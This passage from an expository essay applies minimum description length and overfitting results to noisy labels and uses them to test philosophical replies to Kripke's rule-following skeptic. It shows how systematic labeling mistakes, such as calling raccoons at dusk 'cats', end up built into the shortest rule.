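Suppose we drop the exception list and look for the shortest rule that reproduces all the labels, errors included. *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (Manoj and Srebro, 2023) shows that this rule behaves quite differently from the intended concept with 30 memorized exceptions.

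An exception list can refer to pictures by number, because the reader has the same numbered pictures. A rule has to work on any picture, so it must recognize the 30 animals by their features. If it takes 20 bits to tell one picture from all the others, memorizing 30 of them takes 600 bits. A shorter rule uses a function that turns any picture into an arbitrary but repeatable "flip" or "keep", with "flip" coming up 3% of the time. The rule labels each picture as "cat" would, then reverses the label if the function yields "flip". Such a function has about one chance in 2^194 of flipping exactly the 30 mislabeled animals. We can therefore expect to find one that works in a numbered collection of somewhat more than 2^194 such functions, and its number takes about 194 bits to write.

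The function also flips 3% of the verdicts on new animals, and these flips have nothing to do with the labeler's errors. If the labeler keeps making 3% random errors, the rule will disagree with a new label whenever the labeler or the function is wrong but not both, which happens 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 of the time, or about 5.8%. "Cat" alone would disagree with 3% of new labels. A zoologist would find about 3% of the rule's verdicts wrong, the same as the labeler's error rate. The longer rule that memorized the 30 pictures would be wrong about almost no new animals.

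Manoj and Srebro prove that the shortest program behaves this way. They assume that each label is some program's verdict, flipped at random with probability *L*, independently of the case, and that the same case never appears with two different labels. As the number of labels grows, the shortest perfect fit's error rate on new labels approaches 2*L*(1 − *L*). If the errors can depend on the case in any way, they prove a weaker guarantee, that the long-run error rate is at most 1 − 2^(−*H(L)*), where *H(L)* = −*L* log₂ *L* − (1 − *L*) log₂(1 − *L*) is the average number of bits per label needed to record whether the label is an error. When 3% of labels are errors, this bound is about 12.6%.

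*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves matching results for simplified neural networks, whose connection weights are 0 or 1 and whose units are either on or off. It studies the smallest network of a given depth that reproduces every label, and a network drawn at random from all those that do. For both, the error is close to 2*L*(1 − *L*) when the flips are independent of the input, and below roughly 1 − 2^(−*H(L)*) otherwise. The proof builds a network in which some units compute the true rule, others compute the flips, and two final layers combine them. The flips take up about *H(L)* weights per label. The theorems require many more labels than the square of the number of input bits, but few enough that the same input is unlikely to appear twice. They don't cover networks trained in the usual way, by adjusting the weights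 step by step, although Harel and colleagues note that the predicted error resembles what experiments on trained networks have found.

*Overfitting* means fitting the accidents of a sample along with its regularities. These learners overfit only to a limited extent, because whenever the noise is below 50%, their error is too, which is better than a coin toss. The exception list still helps, because it keeps the random errors outside the rule, where they don't affect new cases.

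### How heavily to charge for the rule

The exception list doesn't remove overfitting altogether. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, studied the same code with one extra number, λ, which multiplies the length of the rule:

λ *L(H)* + log₂ C(*n*, *k*)

Ordinary MDL sets λ to 1. If the errors are random, meaning that the chance of a flip depends only on the case's correct label, ordinary MDL's error on new labels falls to that of the best rule as the number of labels grows. But there is no general guarantee of how soon, because for any number of labels, some combination of code and data will still leave the error noticeably higher.

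Without that assumption, ordinary MDL can fail even with unlimited labels, as Grünwald and Langford showed in 2004. Zhu and Srebro derived the exact worst-case long-run error, 1 − 2^(−*H(L)*), where *L* is now the error rate of the best short rule. The same expression limits the error of the shortest perfect fit.

Their example can be worked through with our numbers. Suppose that, besides the good rule, which disagrees with 3% of the labels, the code includes an endless numbered series of bad rules, each of which disagrees with 12% of the labels, independently of the others. The chance that a particular bad rule matches all 1,000 labels by luck is 0.88 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 2^184, so we can expect to find one that does among the first 2^184 or so. Writing its number takes about 184 bits and it has no exceptions to list, whereas listing the good rule's 30 exceptions takes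 191 bits. Both messages need a smaller number of additional bits, but these matter less and less as the labels accumulate. The shortest message therefore contains a lucky rule that will disagree with 12% of new labels.

This depends on each bad rule carrying a little independent evidence about the label, which is an odd feature of the example. Together, the bad rules would predict the good rule's exceptions, so those exceptions are not random in the required sense. Zhu and Srebro also allow any way of assigning lengths to rules, so their figure is an upper bound, and a sensible code may do far better.

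The remedy is to give the rule's length more weight, λ. If λ grows with the number of labels *n*, but more slowly than *n*/log *n*, the learned rule's error falls to that of the best short rule, whatever the labeling mistakes are like. The best λ is roughly √(*n* / (*L* + log₂ *n*)), where *L* is the rule's length in bits. For 1,000 labels and a 100-bit rule, that is about 3. If λ grows too fast, the data no longer affect the choice, and the method may pick a useless rule because it is short.

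| Method | Errors in the labels | Long-run error on new labels, if the best rule misses 3% | If it misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest rule that fits every label | Random | 5.8% | 18% |
| Shortest rule that fits every label | Of any kind | At most 12.6% | At most 27.8% |
| Rule and exception list, λ = 1 | Random | 3% | 10% |
| Rule and exception list, λ = 1 | Of any kind | Up to 12.6% | Up to 27.8% |
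| Rule and exception list, λ growing suitably | Of any kind | 3% | 10% |

The last row offers only limited reassurance, because all these figures measure agreement with the labeler, and the best short rule may not be the intended concept. Raising λ also makes it harder to learn a clause for hairless cats. With λ at 3, a 40-bit clause counts as 120 bits, and it takes 17 hairless cats to justify it instead of five. A higher λ therefore keeps out true but rarely needed clauses as well as rules that fit by luck.

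The same problem arises when a learner spreads its confidence over many rules instead of choosing one. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026) studies learners that draw one of these rules at random for each prediction, and finds the same worst-case error as for a single chosen rule at every fixed λ. Standard Bayesian prediction, which weighs every rule by its probability given the labels, also fails to reach the best rule's error in the worst case, and it is still unknown whether the remedy works for it. For the learner that draws rules at random, raising λ is equivalent to starting with an assumption about the labeler's error rate that changes with the number of labels, and no fixed assumption works. Such a changing assumption is hard to interpret as a belief about the labeler, whose error rate doesn't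 depend on how many labels we have collected.

### Learning logical rules from noisy examples

Researchers have used MDL to learn categories from examples since at least 1989, when *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest) applied it to decision trees, which sort cases into classes through a series of questions. MDL is especially useful in inductive logic programming, where a program searches for explicit logical rules that account for examples. In a classic puzzle from the field, the goal is to find a rule that separates five eastbound trains from five westbound ones. One solution is that a train is eastbound if it has a short, two-wheeled car with a closed roof.

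*Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (Wahlig, 2021) modifies Popper, a system that accepts only rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. A single wrong label therefore either forces Popper into a rule that fits the mistake or leaves it with no rule at all. Wahlig's version weighs a rule's accuracy against its size, as minimum description length does. In his experiments, it usually learned better than the original Popper from noisy examples and about as well from clean ones, but it took longer.

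*Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of scoring rules. A simple MDL score adds the number of conditions in a rule to the number of examples it gets wrong, so an extra condition is worth including only if it corrects more than one example. The paper's own score follows a closely related principle, *minimum message length*, and counts the bits in a message that states the rule and then the examples. In its worked example, the numbers 2 and 5 belong to a category and 3 does not. The rule "prime" fits 2 and 5 and treats 3 as an exception. Stating the rule and its estimated reliability takes 12.1 bits, and stating the examples with the rule's help takes 5.4. The total is 17.5 bits, but naming three numbers below ten and giving their labels without a rule would take only about 10, so three examples are too few to justify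 this rule.

To test the scores, Sharma and colleagues generated 10,000 random rules for each of 30 tasks and let each score pick the best. They then randomly relabeled between 10% and 50% of the training examples. The two scores were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference at any noise level. This suggests that exactly how a score counts exceptions matters little when the errors are random and the examples are balanced. It doesn't show that either score recovers the right rule under heavy noise, and the team suspected that their own score assumed too low an error rate.

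The exact count mattered more when examples were few or one-sided. The message-length score was more accurate at every training size from 1 to 500 examples, by 6.8 percentage points with a single example. With positive examples only, the simple score favors the rule that everything belongs to the category, which is as short as possible and makes no errors. The message-length score avoids this by also counting the bits needed to describe which cases turned up among the examples. If everything counted as a cat, it would be an unlikely coincidence that all the examples were cats, and describing that coincidence takes many bits. Records of speech are often one-sided like this, because people call cats "cat" much more often than they say that something isn't one.

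### People who learn a rule with exceptions

Psychologists have proposed that people learn categories in a similar way. In the RULEX ("rule plus exception") model of Robert Nosofsky, Thomas Palmeri and Stephen McKinley (1994), a learner tries simple rules, settles for one that mostly works, and memorizes the occasional cases it misses. Noah Goodman and colleagues (2008) modeled a learner who compares logical formulas, starts out favoring short ones, and allows each example a small chance of being an outlier. A probability of *p* corresponds to a code length of −log₂ *p* bits, so this learner balances the length of a formula against the number of outliers essentially as MDL does. But every outlier adds the same number of bits in this model, whereas each new entry on an exception list adds fewer bits than the one before. With 1,000 labels, the first entry adds 10 bits and the thirtieth adds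 5.

Experiments give this picture some support. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, tested people on categories ranging from regular to highly irregular and found that MDL gave a good account of how well they learned them. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* likewise reports that people's ability to learn a concept depends heavily on its complexity, and contrasts this with the more popular theories that people mainly store examples. In *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) found that a new information-theoretic model explained people's choices in three classic experiments at least as well as four older models.

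In experiments like these, the researcher has already decided which items belong to the category. The results are evidence about which rules people find easy to learn, but they give no reason to regard exceptions as mistakes. Exceptions are often right. For example, the shortest description of an English speaker's past tenses would include the rule of adding "-ed" and list "went" as an exception, even though "went" is the right form and adults correct children who say "goed".

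## Does the best overall fit answer Kripke's objection?

An exception list can contain both "went" and the label on a dusk raccoon, but speakers say "went" even when they are speaking carefully, whereas the labeler in the cat example would take back the raccoon's label after seeing the animal in daylight. We can tell the two apart by looking at the rest of what the speaker says and does, and some philosophers have based a reply to Kripke on this. They argue that a word's meaning is fixed by the best interpretation of all the speaker's uses and dispositions together, rather than by any single disposition, and that a mistake is a use that conflicts with the rest.

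### How fallible uses can fix a meaning

This view is a form of *holism*, and Jackman defends it against Kripke. Jackman suspects that Kripke thought of past uses as like the numbers in an intelligence test, where someone has to continue a series such as 1, 4, 7, 10, 13. The numbers in the series can't be wrong, and they alone justify the next one. On that model, dispositions can't help fix a meaning, because people are disposed to err. But people have also made errors in the past, and nobody concludes that their past sums are irrelevant to what they meant by "plus".

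Jackman shows what would follow if we did infer this. He invents a function, "fuss", which gives zero for any two numbers. If past uses didn't count, a skeptic could claim that we have always meant fuss by "plus" and have been getting our sums wrong. To exclude fuss, we have to let past uses count even though some of them are mistaken, and then we can't exclude dispositions merely because they are fallible.

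On this account, interpretation starts from all the sentences that a speaker holds true, including those the speaker would accept if asked. We then look for the meanings that best fit the whole collection. Philosophers disagree about whether "best" means the most truth, the most coherence, or the closest match to what a typical person would believe. Jackman doesn't need to settle this, because some of the speaker's sentences turn out false on every version. He describes meaning as the "center of gravity" of our use. Every use affects the center, but a particular use can still be far from it.

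On this account, a labeler's disposition to call a raccoon at dusk a "cat" counts in favor of the word applying to it, but doesn't settle the matter as it would on a simple dispositional account, because the labeler's firmer habits outweigh it. Similarly, if someone would answer 125 to 68 + 57, we should presume that the answer is right. To show otherwise, a skeptic has to find something more firmly settled in the person's use that conflicts with it, and Jackman doubts that there is any such thing. He argues that even if the skeptic found enough conflicts, this would only show that the person had, surprisingly, meant quus, so there would still be a fact about what they meant.

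Guardo asked for a reason why some dispositions should determine what is correct when others do not. Jackman can answer that all of them contribute. But he gives some more weight than others, so he still has to explain where the weights come from. In the version he prefers, they come from the speaker. The sentences that count are the ones the speaker would keep after becoming aware of all the conflicts among them.

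### What stops every use from coming out true

Suppose the best interpretation were the one that made the most sentences true. Reading "cat" as "cat, or raccoon in poor light" makes all 30 dusk labels true. It seems to falsify another sentence the labeler accepts, that cats don't turn into raccoons when someone shines a light on them. But we can keep that sentence true by reinterpreting "turn into" so that it doesn't cover changes of lighting. If we reinterpret enough words, almost everything the speaker accepts becomes true, and hardly any use is a mistake.

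Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, uses Nelson Goodman's word "grue" to illustrate the difficulty. In Wright's version, something is grue if it is green before a certain date, or blue from that date on. Suppose a speaker recalls once thinking, "By 'green' I don't mean anything that would require an object to change color on a particular date." This seems to rule out grue, but the skeptic can reply that by "color" the speaker meant "schmolor", which is related to grue as color is related to green. A general thought like this rules out a bent meaning only if its own words have their ordinary meanings.

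Each of these rescues requires further clauses, so a preference for simple interpretations would count against them. Jackman points out that people have some dispositions even for numbers too long for anyone to read. Asked to add 1 to an enormous number that ends in 7, they would change the 7 to an 8 without looking at the digits before it. This excludes a function that agrees with addition up to some enormous number and gives 5 after that. Jackman concedes that it is harder to exclude a function whose answers for such numbers are wrong by a single digit. A preference for simplicity would also favor addition over that function, because the function needs an extra clause.

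In *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, Kowalenko (2003) argues that we make a choice of this sort even earlier, when we ascribe a disposition. When we say that someone is disposed to add, we go beyond the answers they have given and usually overlook a few of them, much as scientists do when they draw a smooth curve through scattered measurements. Kowalenko argues that ascribing a disposition is an implicit form of curve-fitting, even if the data aren't numbers and nobody draws a curve. He also warns that we can make any ascription true by choosing the right ideal conditions, so we need limits on what we may idealize away.

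Kowalenko discusses the *Akaike information criterion*, which scores a curve by adding a fixed penalty for each adjustable number in the curve to a measure of how badly it misses the data. The curve with the lowest score should best predict new data from the same source. The penalty is about 1.4 bits per adjustable number, however many data points there are. In a typical two-part code, it is about 5 bits with 1,000 points and grows as points are added. Both methods trade misses against complexity, but predicting new data from the same source isn't the same as finding out what someone means, because new data from the person who never carries would be more answers like 115.

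Kowalenko thinks this makes the appeal to dispositions circular. Kripke's and Goodman's problems are about what justifies choosing one curve over another when both fit the data. Dispositions can't solve such a problem if we identify them by choosing a curve. He concludes that only a method for judging idealizations could break the circle, and he doesn't expect much help from natural science, which relies on idealization everywhere. A holist who openly appeals to simplicity at least acknowledges the choice, but still has to defend it.

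### Simplicity as evidence, or as part of the fact

Kripke rejected the appeal to simplicity (p. 38). He set aside complaints that simplicity is relative or hard to define, because he saw a more basic problem. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses if we already know what they claim. But the skeptic denies that there is any fact for "I meant plus" and "I meant quus" to be about, and the simplicity of a hypothesis can't create one.

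Kripke compared meaning with electrons (p. 39). We can't see electrons directly, so when two theories about them fit the experiments equally well, we may prefer the simpler one. A being who could see electrons directly wouldn't need simplicity to choose. But the skeptic claims that even this being would find nothing that made it true that someone meant plus. Wright makes the same point by imagining a speaker with perfect recall of everything they have ever done, thought and felt. If this speaker still can't justify the claim to have meant green, lack of information can't be the reason.

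The holist can reply that the best fit is itself the fact about what a speaker means. To mean plus is to have uses and dispositions that plus fits best, balancing simplicity against misses. Someone who knew everything a speaker does and would do could work out which function the speaker means. Simplicity would then be part of what makes it true that the speaker means plus, rather than evidence of a hidden fact. Similarly, a chair's center of gravity depends entirely on how the chair's mass is distributed and isn't an extra particle inside it.

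Pérez Otero (2016), in *Respuestas disposicionalistas al problema wittgensteiniano-kripkeano sobre el significado*, builds simplicity into a dispositional account in this way. On his account, someone means addition by "+" if three conditions hold:

1. In normal conditions, the person is disposed to give the sum in *basic cases*, the paradigm cases that anyone who has learned to add gets right.
2. The person doesn't believe that the operation is defined for only some of the numbers.
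3. Addition is the simplest mathematical operation that extends this disposition to all the other numbers.

The version he prefers also requires the disposition to have a purpose, as a heart's disposition to pump blood does. A learner's habit of answering 5 to 2 + 3 has a purpose because the answers it produced during learning helped it last.

Pérez Otero accepts Kripke's argument against choosing the simpler of two hypotheses about what someone meant, but denies that it affects his third condition. That condition concerns how a disposition relates to mathematical operations and doesn't require the speaker to have any idea of simplicity. The drawback is that simplicity then can't guide the speaker or justify an answer, and Kripke thought that whatever fixes meaning must do both. Pérez Otero regards that demand as optional, but anyone who accepts it will find his account incomplete.

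In a footnote (n. 25), Kripke considered a very similar proposal. It uses a measure of simplicity to define the function a person means as the one computed by the simplest program roughly compatible with their physical makeup. Suppose brain scientists discovered that this program does not compute addition. Kripke asked whether that would show that the person did not mean addition, and he clearly expected the answer to be no.

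Pérez Otero replies that such a discovery may be impossible, and that in any case we can't be wrong in saying that we mean addition by "addition". At most, he argues, the proposal implies that people in very different circumstances would have used the word for something else, just as they might have used "cat" for dogs. This doesn't seem to meet the objection, because Kripke was imagining a discovery about our actual brains. If the proposal and the discovery were both correct, we could still say that we mean addition by "addition", but the word would stand for a function we wouldn't recognize. Jackman responds to quus more straightforwardly, by accepting that if enough of a person's use really did favor another function, the person meant that function.

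### The person who never carries

The person who never carries is a more ordinary example of what Kripke imagines discovering. Suppose we have 1,000 of this person's written answers to sums of two-digit numbers. If "+" means addition, about 450 of the answers are wrong, and listing these exceptions takes about 1,000 bits. If "+" means the column-by-column rule, there are no exceptions. The column rule is also arguably shorter, because it is the school method of adding without the instruction to carry. On written sums alone, a two-part code is therefore shorter for the mistaken rule than for addition. Changing the language of the code wouldn't reverse this for long. A language with a symbol for addition might shorten the code for addition by a fixed number of bits, but each further written sum adds about one bit to the exception list.

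On Pérez Otero's account, not all of the written sums count. If the basic cases are sums of single-digit numbers, the person gets them all right, and the column rule agrees with addition on all of them. The column rule is then the simpler extension if we treat it as a procedure for writing digits, but it is more complicated than addition as an operation on numbers, because its result depends on how we write the numbers down. If we write 68 and 57 in base twelve, for example, the rule gives the number 113 instead of 115. We can define addition without mentioning digits, by counting on from one number as many steps as the other. Pérez Otero's third condition concerns operations on numbers, so addition is probably the simpler extension in the relevant sense, which makes 115 a mistake.

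Javier González de Prado raised a difficulty for this answer. Someone could agree with us on the basic cases and then systematically depart from us because that is how they go on, not out of carelessness. Intuitively, this person follows a different rule correctly. Pérez Otero responds that basic cases vary from person to person, and that this person's basic cases include some where they differ from us. But the person who never carries could be described either as making mistakes or as following a different rule. To decide whether 68 + 57 is one of their basic cases, we need to know whether 115 is a slip or simply how they go on, which is what we were trying to find out. Pérez Otero suspects that we can explain the notion of a basic case only by giving examples.

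Holism can use more evidence than answers to sums. *The Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (2025) describes an adult called Johnson who has always forgotten to carry, but who correctly answers general questions about addition. For example, he agrees that it is associative, meaning that it doesn't matter how we group three numbers when we add them. His own method isn't associative. Adding 5 and 5 gives him 10, and adding 10 more gives 20. But if he adds 5 and 10 first, he gets 15, and adding the other 5 gives him 10, because he writes down the 0 from 5 + 5 and drops the 1. If he also believes that adding pebbles to a pile never makes it smaller, his method conflicts with that too, since it takes him from 15 to 10.

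Wright's skeptic would say that Johnson might also mean something nonstandard by "associative". That is possible, but we would then have to reinterpret "smaller" and "pile" too, and each change would make the interpretation longer. Simplicity therefore counts against the nonstandard reading here.

Suppose Johnson now puts 68 red pebbles and 57 blue ones in a heap, agrees that the heap contains 68 + 57 pebbles, and counts 125. Kripke anticipated an appeal to counting (p. 16), and his skeptic replies that "count" might have meant "quount", which is like counting except that it gives 5 for any heap formed from two others if one of them had 57 or more items. That reply works if only past counts matter and Johnson has never counted such a heap, but it fails once we include what he would do, because he would count this heap and reach 125.

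No single function for "+" makes all of Johnson's statements true. If we only counted statements, the column rule might fit best, since his 450 wrong written answers could easily outnumber the heaps he has counted. Jackman says the balance isn't strictly numerical, because some beliefs are more central than others. In his preferred version, the fit depends on which statements Johnson would give up. If he sees 125 pebbles and crosses out the 115 on his paper, he is treating the heap as the standard. If he would do the same for every sum he checked with pebbles, the 450 wrong answers get no weight.

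Simplicity alone wouldn't give this result. The shortest description of everything Johnson does would include the column rule for sums on paper and counting for heaps, with no exceptions. To find a mistake, we have to insist that "+" means the same thing in both cases and then ask which answers Johnson would withdraw.

His willingness to accept correction helps only because he also counts heaps. Someone who deferred to anybody might accept a table for the column rule from a confident teacher. But that table would conflict with Johnson's heaps just as his written answers do, so he would have a reason to reject it. Berg's speaker who calls both elms and beeches "elm" may be in a similar position. If the speaker would stop calling a beech "elm" after talking to a gardener, the holist can treat the earlier use as a mistake.

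Another person might refuse to cross out 115, saying that the heap has nothing to do with what goes under the line. If this person also rejected the claim that the heap contains 68 + 57 pebbles, the column rule would fit their use of "+" better than addition would, and we could reasonably say that they mean something else by the sign. Many cases will fall between this person and Johnson, and in some of them there may be no best interpretation. Jackman accepts that our use leaves words such as "red" and "table" without sharp boundaries, but admits that indeterminate mathematical terms would be at least somewhat paradoxical.

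### When the theory overrules a common verdict

If simplicity helps fix meaning, it may sometimes overrule a judgment that nearly everyone shares. Weatherson (2003) considers this possibility for the word "knows" in *What Good are Counterexamples?* On a traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published two cases that most philosophers regard as refuting this. In one of them, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. In fact, Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet most people who hear the story say he doesn't know it.

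Weatherson agrees that it seems this way but denies that this settles the matter. He thinks a word means the property that best balances agreement with our judgments against simplicity and theoretical importance. He borrows from David Lewis the idea that some properties are more *natural* than others. *Epistemological Naturalness* (Drobňák 2018) describes the standard reading, on which a property's naturalness depends on how briefly we can define it in fundamental terms. Philosophers have spent decades adding conditions to justified true belief without agreeing on a successful analysis. Weatherson takes this failure as evidence that no reasonably natural property closely matches the way we use "knows". If so, justified true belief might be the closest natural property despite the Gettier cases, and the common verdict on them would be wrong. He considers this "possible (although perhaps not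 likely)".

People have shared mistakes about their own words before. Weatherson's examples are those who once said that whales were fish and that the sun was not a star. They said something false, and we don't suppose that they meant something different by "fish" or "star". To explain when a strange use does show a different meaning, he borrows the philosopher Robert Cummins's example of a child who says that it isn't fair for girls to get as much as boys. We suspect that child's politics, but Weatherson adds that if the child says it is fair that dreams are purple, we suspect the child's language. On his view, natural properties are scarce, so a speaker's usage has to change a great deal before a different property fits it best.

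A two-part code would treat the Gettier verdicts much as it treated the hairless cats, which a rule based partly on fur wrongly left out. Suppose a record of 1,000 everyday uses of "knows" contained three Gettier cases and no other exceptions. Listing them would take about 27 bits, probably fewer than any clause that handled them correctly. In a record collected from philosophers, who discuss such cases constantly, the clause might easily be shorter than the list. The meaning of "knows" presumably doesn't depend on which record we have. Weatherson's balance is less sensitive to the choice of record because he gives strong intuitions more weight than weak ones, and gives an intuition less weight if we can explain why people would mistakenly have it.

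Jackman's preferred standard may lead to the opposite verdict. Johnson withdraws 115 when he sees the heap, but philosophers who have thought about Gettier cases for years mostly still say that Smith doesn't know. If they would keep that judgment after fully reviewing its conflicts with everything else they accept, it is one of the judgments that the best interpretation should make true where possible. "Best overall fit" therefore covers at least two theories, and they can classify different uses as mistakes.

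Weinberg and Crowley (2009), in *Loose Constitutivity and Armchair Philosophy*, question whether we can tell which analysis of knowledge is more natural, justified true belief or justified true belief plus a clause that excludes Gettier cases. The longer analysis looks less natural, but "justified" and "belief" also need analysis, and so do the terms we would use to analyze them. If the complete analyses turned out to be lists of all the physical states that count as knowledge, the analysis with the extra clause would have the shorter list, because it applies to fewer states. This argument seems too strong, because it would also make "cat born on a Tuesday" more natural than "cat".

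Their other suggestion is more plausible. Beliefs that our minds produce when working as natural selection designed them to might have more in common with one another than beliefs in general do. A longer analysis that picked out those beliefs could then be the more natural one. *Empirie, Expertise, Analyse* also uses Weatherson's approach to support the usual verdict, by treating knowledge as a gold standard that Smith's belief fails to meet. Weinberg and Crowley conclude that we can't settle such comparisons by reflection alone, since we would need analyses that nobody has completed. They raise a similar problem for Jackman, because several theories of knowledge might make coherent sense of what a speaker says. Jackman replied that truly coherent rivals may not exist once we give enough weight to a speaker's central commitments. Weinberg and Crowley suspect that ordinary speakers have no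 firm commitments about cases as unusual as Smith's.

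## What happens when the mistakes follow a pattern?

Johnson's written answer of 115 counted as a mistake because he also counted pebbles and would cross it out when the heap came to 125. Most collections of labels include no such check, only what someone said once about each case. In version A of the cat example, MDL could pick out the 30 scattered errors from the labels alone. In version B, where the labeler calls every raccoon in poor light a "cat", applying MDL to the labels alone gives a different result.

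### A clause in place of the exception list

We can keep the illustrative bit counts from version A, where the rule "cat" and its exceptions took about 301 bits. In version B, the 30 mislabeled raccoons take just as many bits to list, but a short phrase also describes them. Suppose that adding "or a raccoon in poor light" to the rule takes 40 bits.

| What we write down | Rule | Count of exceptions | Exceptions | Total bits |
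|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 100 | 10 | 191 | 301 |
| "Cat, or a raccoon in poor light" | 140 | 10 | 0 | 150 |

The extra clause halves the length of the message and leaves the exception list empty. If we read the exception list as the list of mistakes, the labeler has made none. Unlike the simple dispositional account, MDL allows for mistakes, but both count the raccoon labels as correct.

Adding random errors doesn't change this. Suppose the labeler also makes 30 random errors, so that 60 labels are wrong. Listing all 60 takes about 323 bits. Adding the raccoon clause takes 40 bits, but then only the 30 random errors need listing, which takes 191 bits, so the message is about 92 bits shorter. The shortest message therefore treats the random errors as exceptions and the raccoons as cats, although both groups of labels are wrong.

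### How many labels it takes

Stating the number of exceptions takes the same number of bits with or without the clause. So if the clause accounts for all *k* errors among *n* labels, it shortens the message when

log₂ C(*n*, *k*) > length of the clause in bits

At an error rate of 3%, 200 labels include 6 errors, and listing them takes about 36 bits. Adding a clause about raccoons to the rule would take 40 bits, so the shortest message uses the rule "cat" and lists the raccoons as exceptions. With 233 labels there are 7 errors, and listing them takes about 43 bits, so the shortest message includes the clause in the rule.

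Below about 130 labels, no rule shortens the message. The shortest message therefore contains the intended concept only between roughly 130 and 233 labels. If the clause took 20 bits instead of 40, there would be no such range, because the first rule to shorten the message would already include the raccoons.

Beyond that point, the clause saves more bits with each added label. At a 3% error rate, the exception list grows by about 0.19 bits per label, while the clause stays the same length. With 10,000 labels, listing the 300 raccoons would take about 1,940 bits, compared with 40 for the clause. Even a mistake so complicated that its clause takes 400 bits would enter the rule after about 2,100 labels.

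More labels from the same person therefore have opposite effects on the two kinds of error. Random errors stay on the exception list however many labels we collect, and the rule they depart from becomes clearer. But each additional raccoon mislabeled at dusk strengthens the case for the clause, so collecting more data to get rid of labeling mistakes makes the simplest fit more likely to include this one.

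Some clauses are true of the intended concept, and these have to shorten the message too. One example is the 40-bit clause for hairless cats, which a rule based partly on fur leaves out. If 1,000 labels include 2 hairless cats and 30 dusk raccoons, the possible messages are:

| Clauses added to the rule | Total bits |
|---|---|
| None | 310 |
| Hairless cats only | 341 |
| Raccoons in poor light only | 169 |
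| Both | 190 |

The shortest message wrongly classifies raccoons in poor light as cats and hairless cats as something else. At these rates, the raccoon clause enters the rule at 233 labels and the clause for hairless cats at about 2,500. Both clauses take 40 bits, and the mistaken one enters sooner only because it applies 15 times as often.

### A labeler who is only sometimes wrong

Few people make the same mistake every time. Suppose the 1,000 labels include 50 raccoons in poor light, and the labeler marks 30 of them "cat" and the other 20 "not cat". The clause removes 30 exceptions but adds 20, because it wrongly predicts "cat" for the raccoons the labeler got right. Listing those 20 takes about 138 bits, which brings the total to 288, still less than the 301 without the clause. The shortest message therefore includes the clause and lists 20 correct labels as exceptions.

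With these lengths, the clause stops shortening the message when the labeler gets more than 22 of the dusk raccoons right. If there were 100 dusk raccoons and the labeler marked 30 of them "cat", the clause would remove 30 exceptions and create 70. The shortest message would then still contain the concept, even though every error involves a raccoon in poor light. The rule changes only if the labeler is wrong more often than right in some set of cases that a fairly short clause can pick out. That set could be narrower than "raccoon in poor light", for instance if the labeler nearly always errs when the raccoon is also facing away.

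### Errors that bunch in the hard cases

Each entry in the exception list takes the same number of bits whether the picture is blurred or clear, as if every label were equally likely to be wrong, however difficult the case. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford traced MDL's failure with unlimited labels to this assumption being false. They first presented the result in 2004, and a journal article followed in 2007.

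Their example, like Zhu and Srebro's, has a good rule, which we can again suppose disagrees with 3% of the labels, and an infinite numbered list of bad rules. But here each case is either easy or hard. On an easy case, every bad rule gives the recorded label. On a hard case, each bad rule has a 50% chance of giving the recorded label, independently of the other bad rules. If 18% of cases are hard, each bad rule disagrees with 9% of the labels.

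Among 1,000 labels, about 180 belong to hard cases, so identifying a bad rule that matches every label by luck takes about 180 bits. Listing the good rule's 30 exceptions takes 191 bits. The difference grows with the number of labels, and with enough of them the shortest message always contains a lucky bad rule. That rule will disagree with 9% of new labels, three times as many as the good rule.

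More generally, MDL can choose a bad rule over the good one in this construction if the bad rule's error rate is below *H(L)*/2, where *L* is the good rule's error rate and *H(L)* is the number of bits per label needed to record which labels are errors. For a good rule that misses 3%, the limit is about 9.7%. Zhu and Srebro later raised this to 12.6% with a harsher example. The gap between *L* and *H(L)*/2 is widest when the good rule misses 20% of the labels, where MDL can choose a rule that misses almost 36%. Bayesian prediction also fails if the bad rules do slightly worse than a coin toss on the hard cases.

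The result requires a code that uses little more than log₂ *k* bits to describe rule number *k*, even for later rules in the series. If the code uses twice that many, the limit of 9.7% drops to about 4.9%. The collection of rules also has to be rich enough to reproduce any labeling of some arbitrarily large sets of cases. Finally, the assumption about errors has to be wrong, because if the labels came from one of the rules, with the same chance of error on every case, Bayesian learning would converge on that rule, by a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962.

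Grünwald and Langford think that modelers can rarely avoid this kind of mismatch, because they seldom know how the errors arise. MDL still fails in a variation on the example where the good rule is the best possible predictor for every case and its errors fall on the hard ones. They concede that their way of turning yes-or-no rules into probabilities is less common in practice than the corresponding method for rules with graded outputs. For decision trees, researchers usually allow a separate error rate in each branch, which avoids the mismatch but greatly enlarges the set of models to choose from.

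The lucky rule in this example is bad at predicting the labeler. The raccoon clause predicts the labeler perfectly, so a method that protects us from lucky rules won't keep the clause out. We can check this with the method that Grünwald and Langford recommend. It chooses the rule with the smallest value of

error rate on the labels + √((*L(H)* ln 2 + ln *n*) / 2*n*)

where *L(H)* is the rule's length in bits and ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 labels in version B, "cat" scores 0.225 and the rule with the raccoon clause scores 0.228, so the method narrowly keeps the intended concept. By 1,200 labels the order has reversed. With the growing weight on rule length that Zhu and Srebro recommend, the clause enters the rule at about 430 labels. Both methods come with a proof that they approach the error rate of the best short rule, and they measure error against the labels. In version B,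 the best short rule by that measure is the one with the clause, so the proofs guarantee that these methods will eventually learn the labeler's mistake.

### Do people's labeling mistakes follow patterns?

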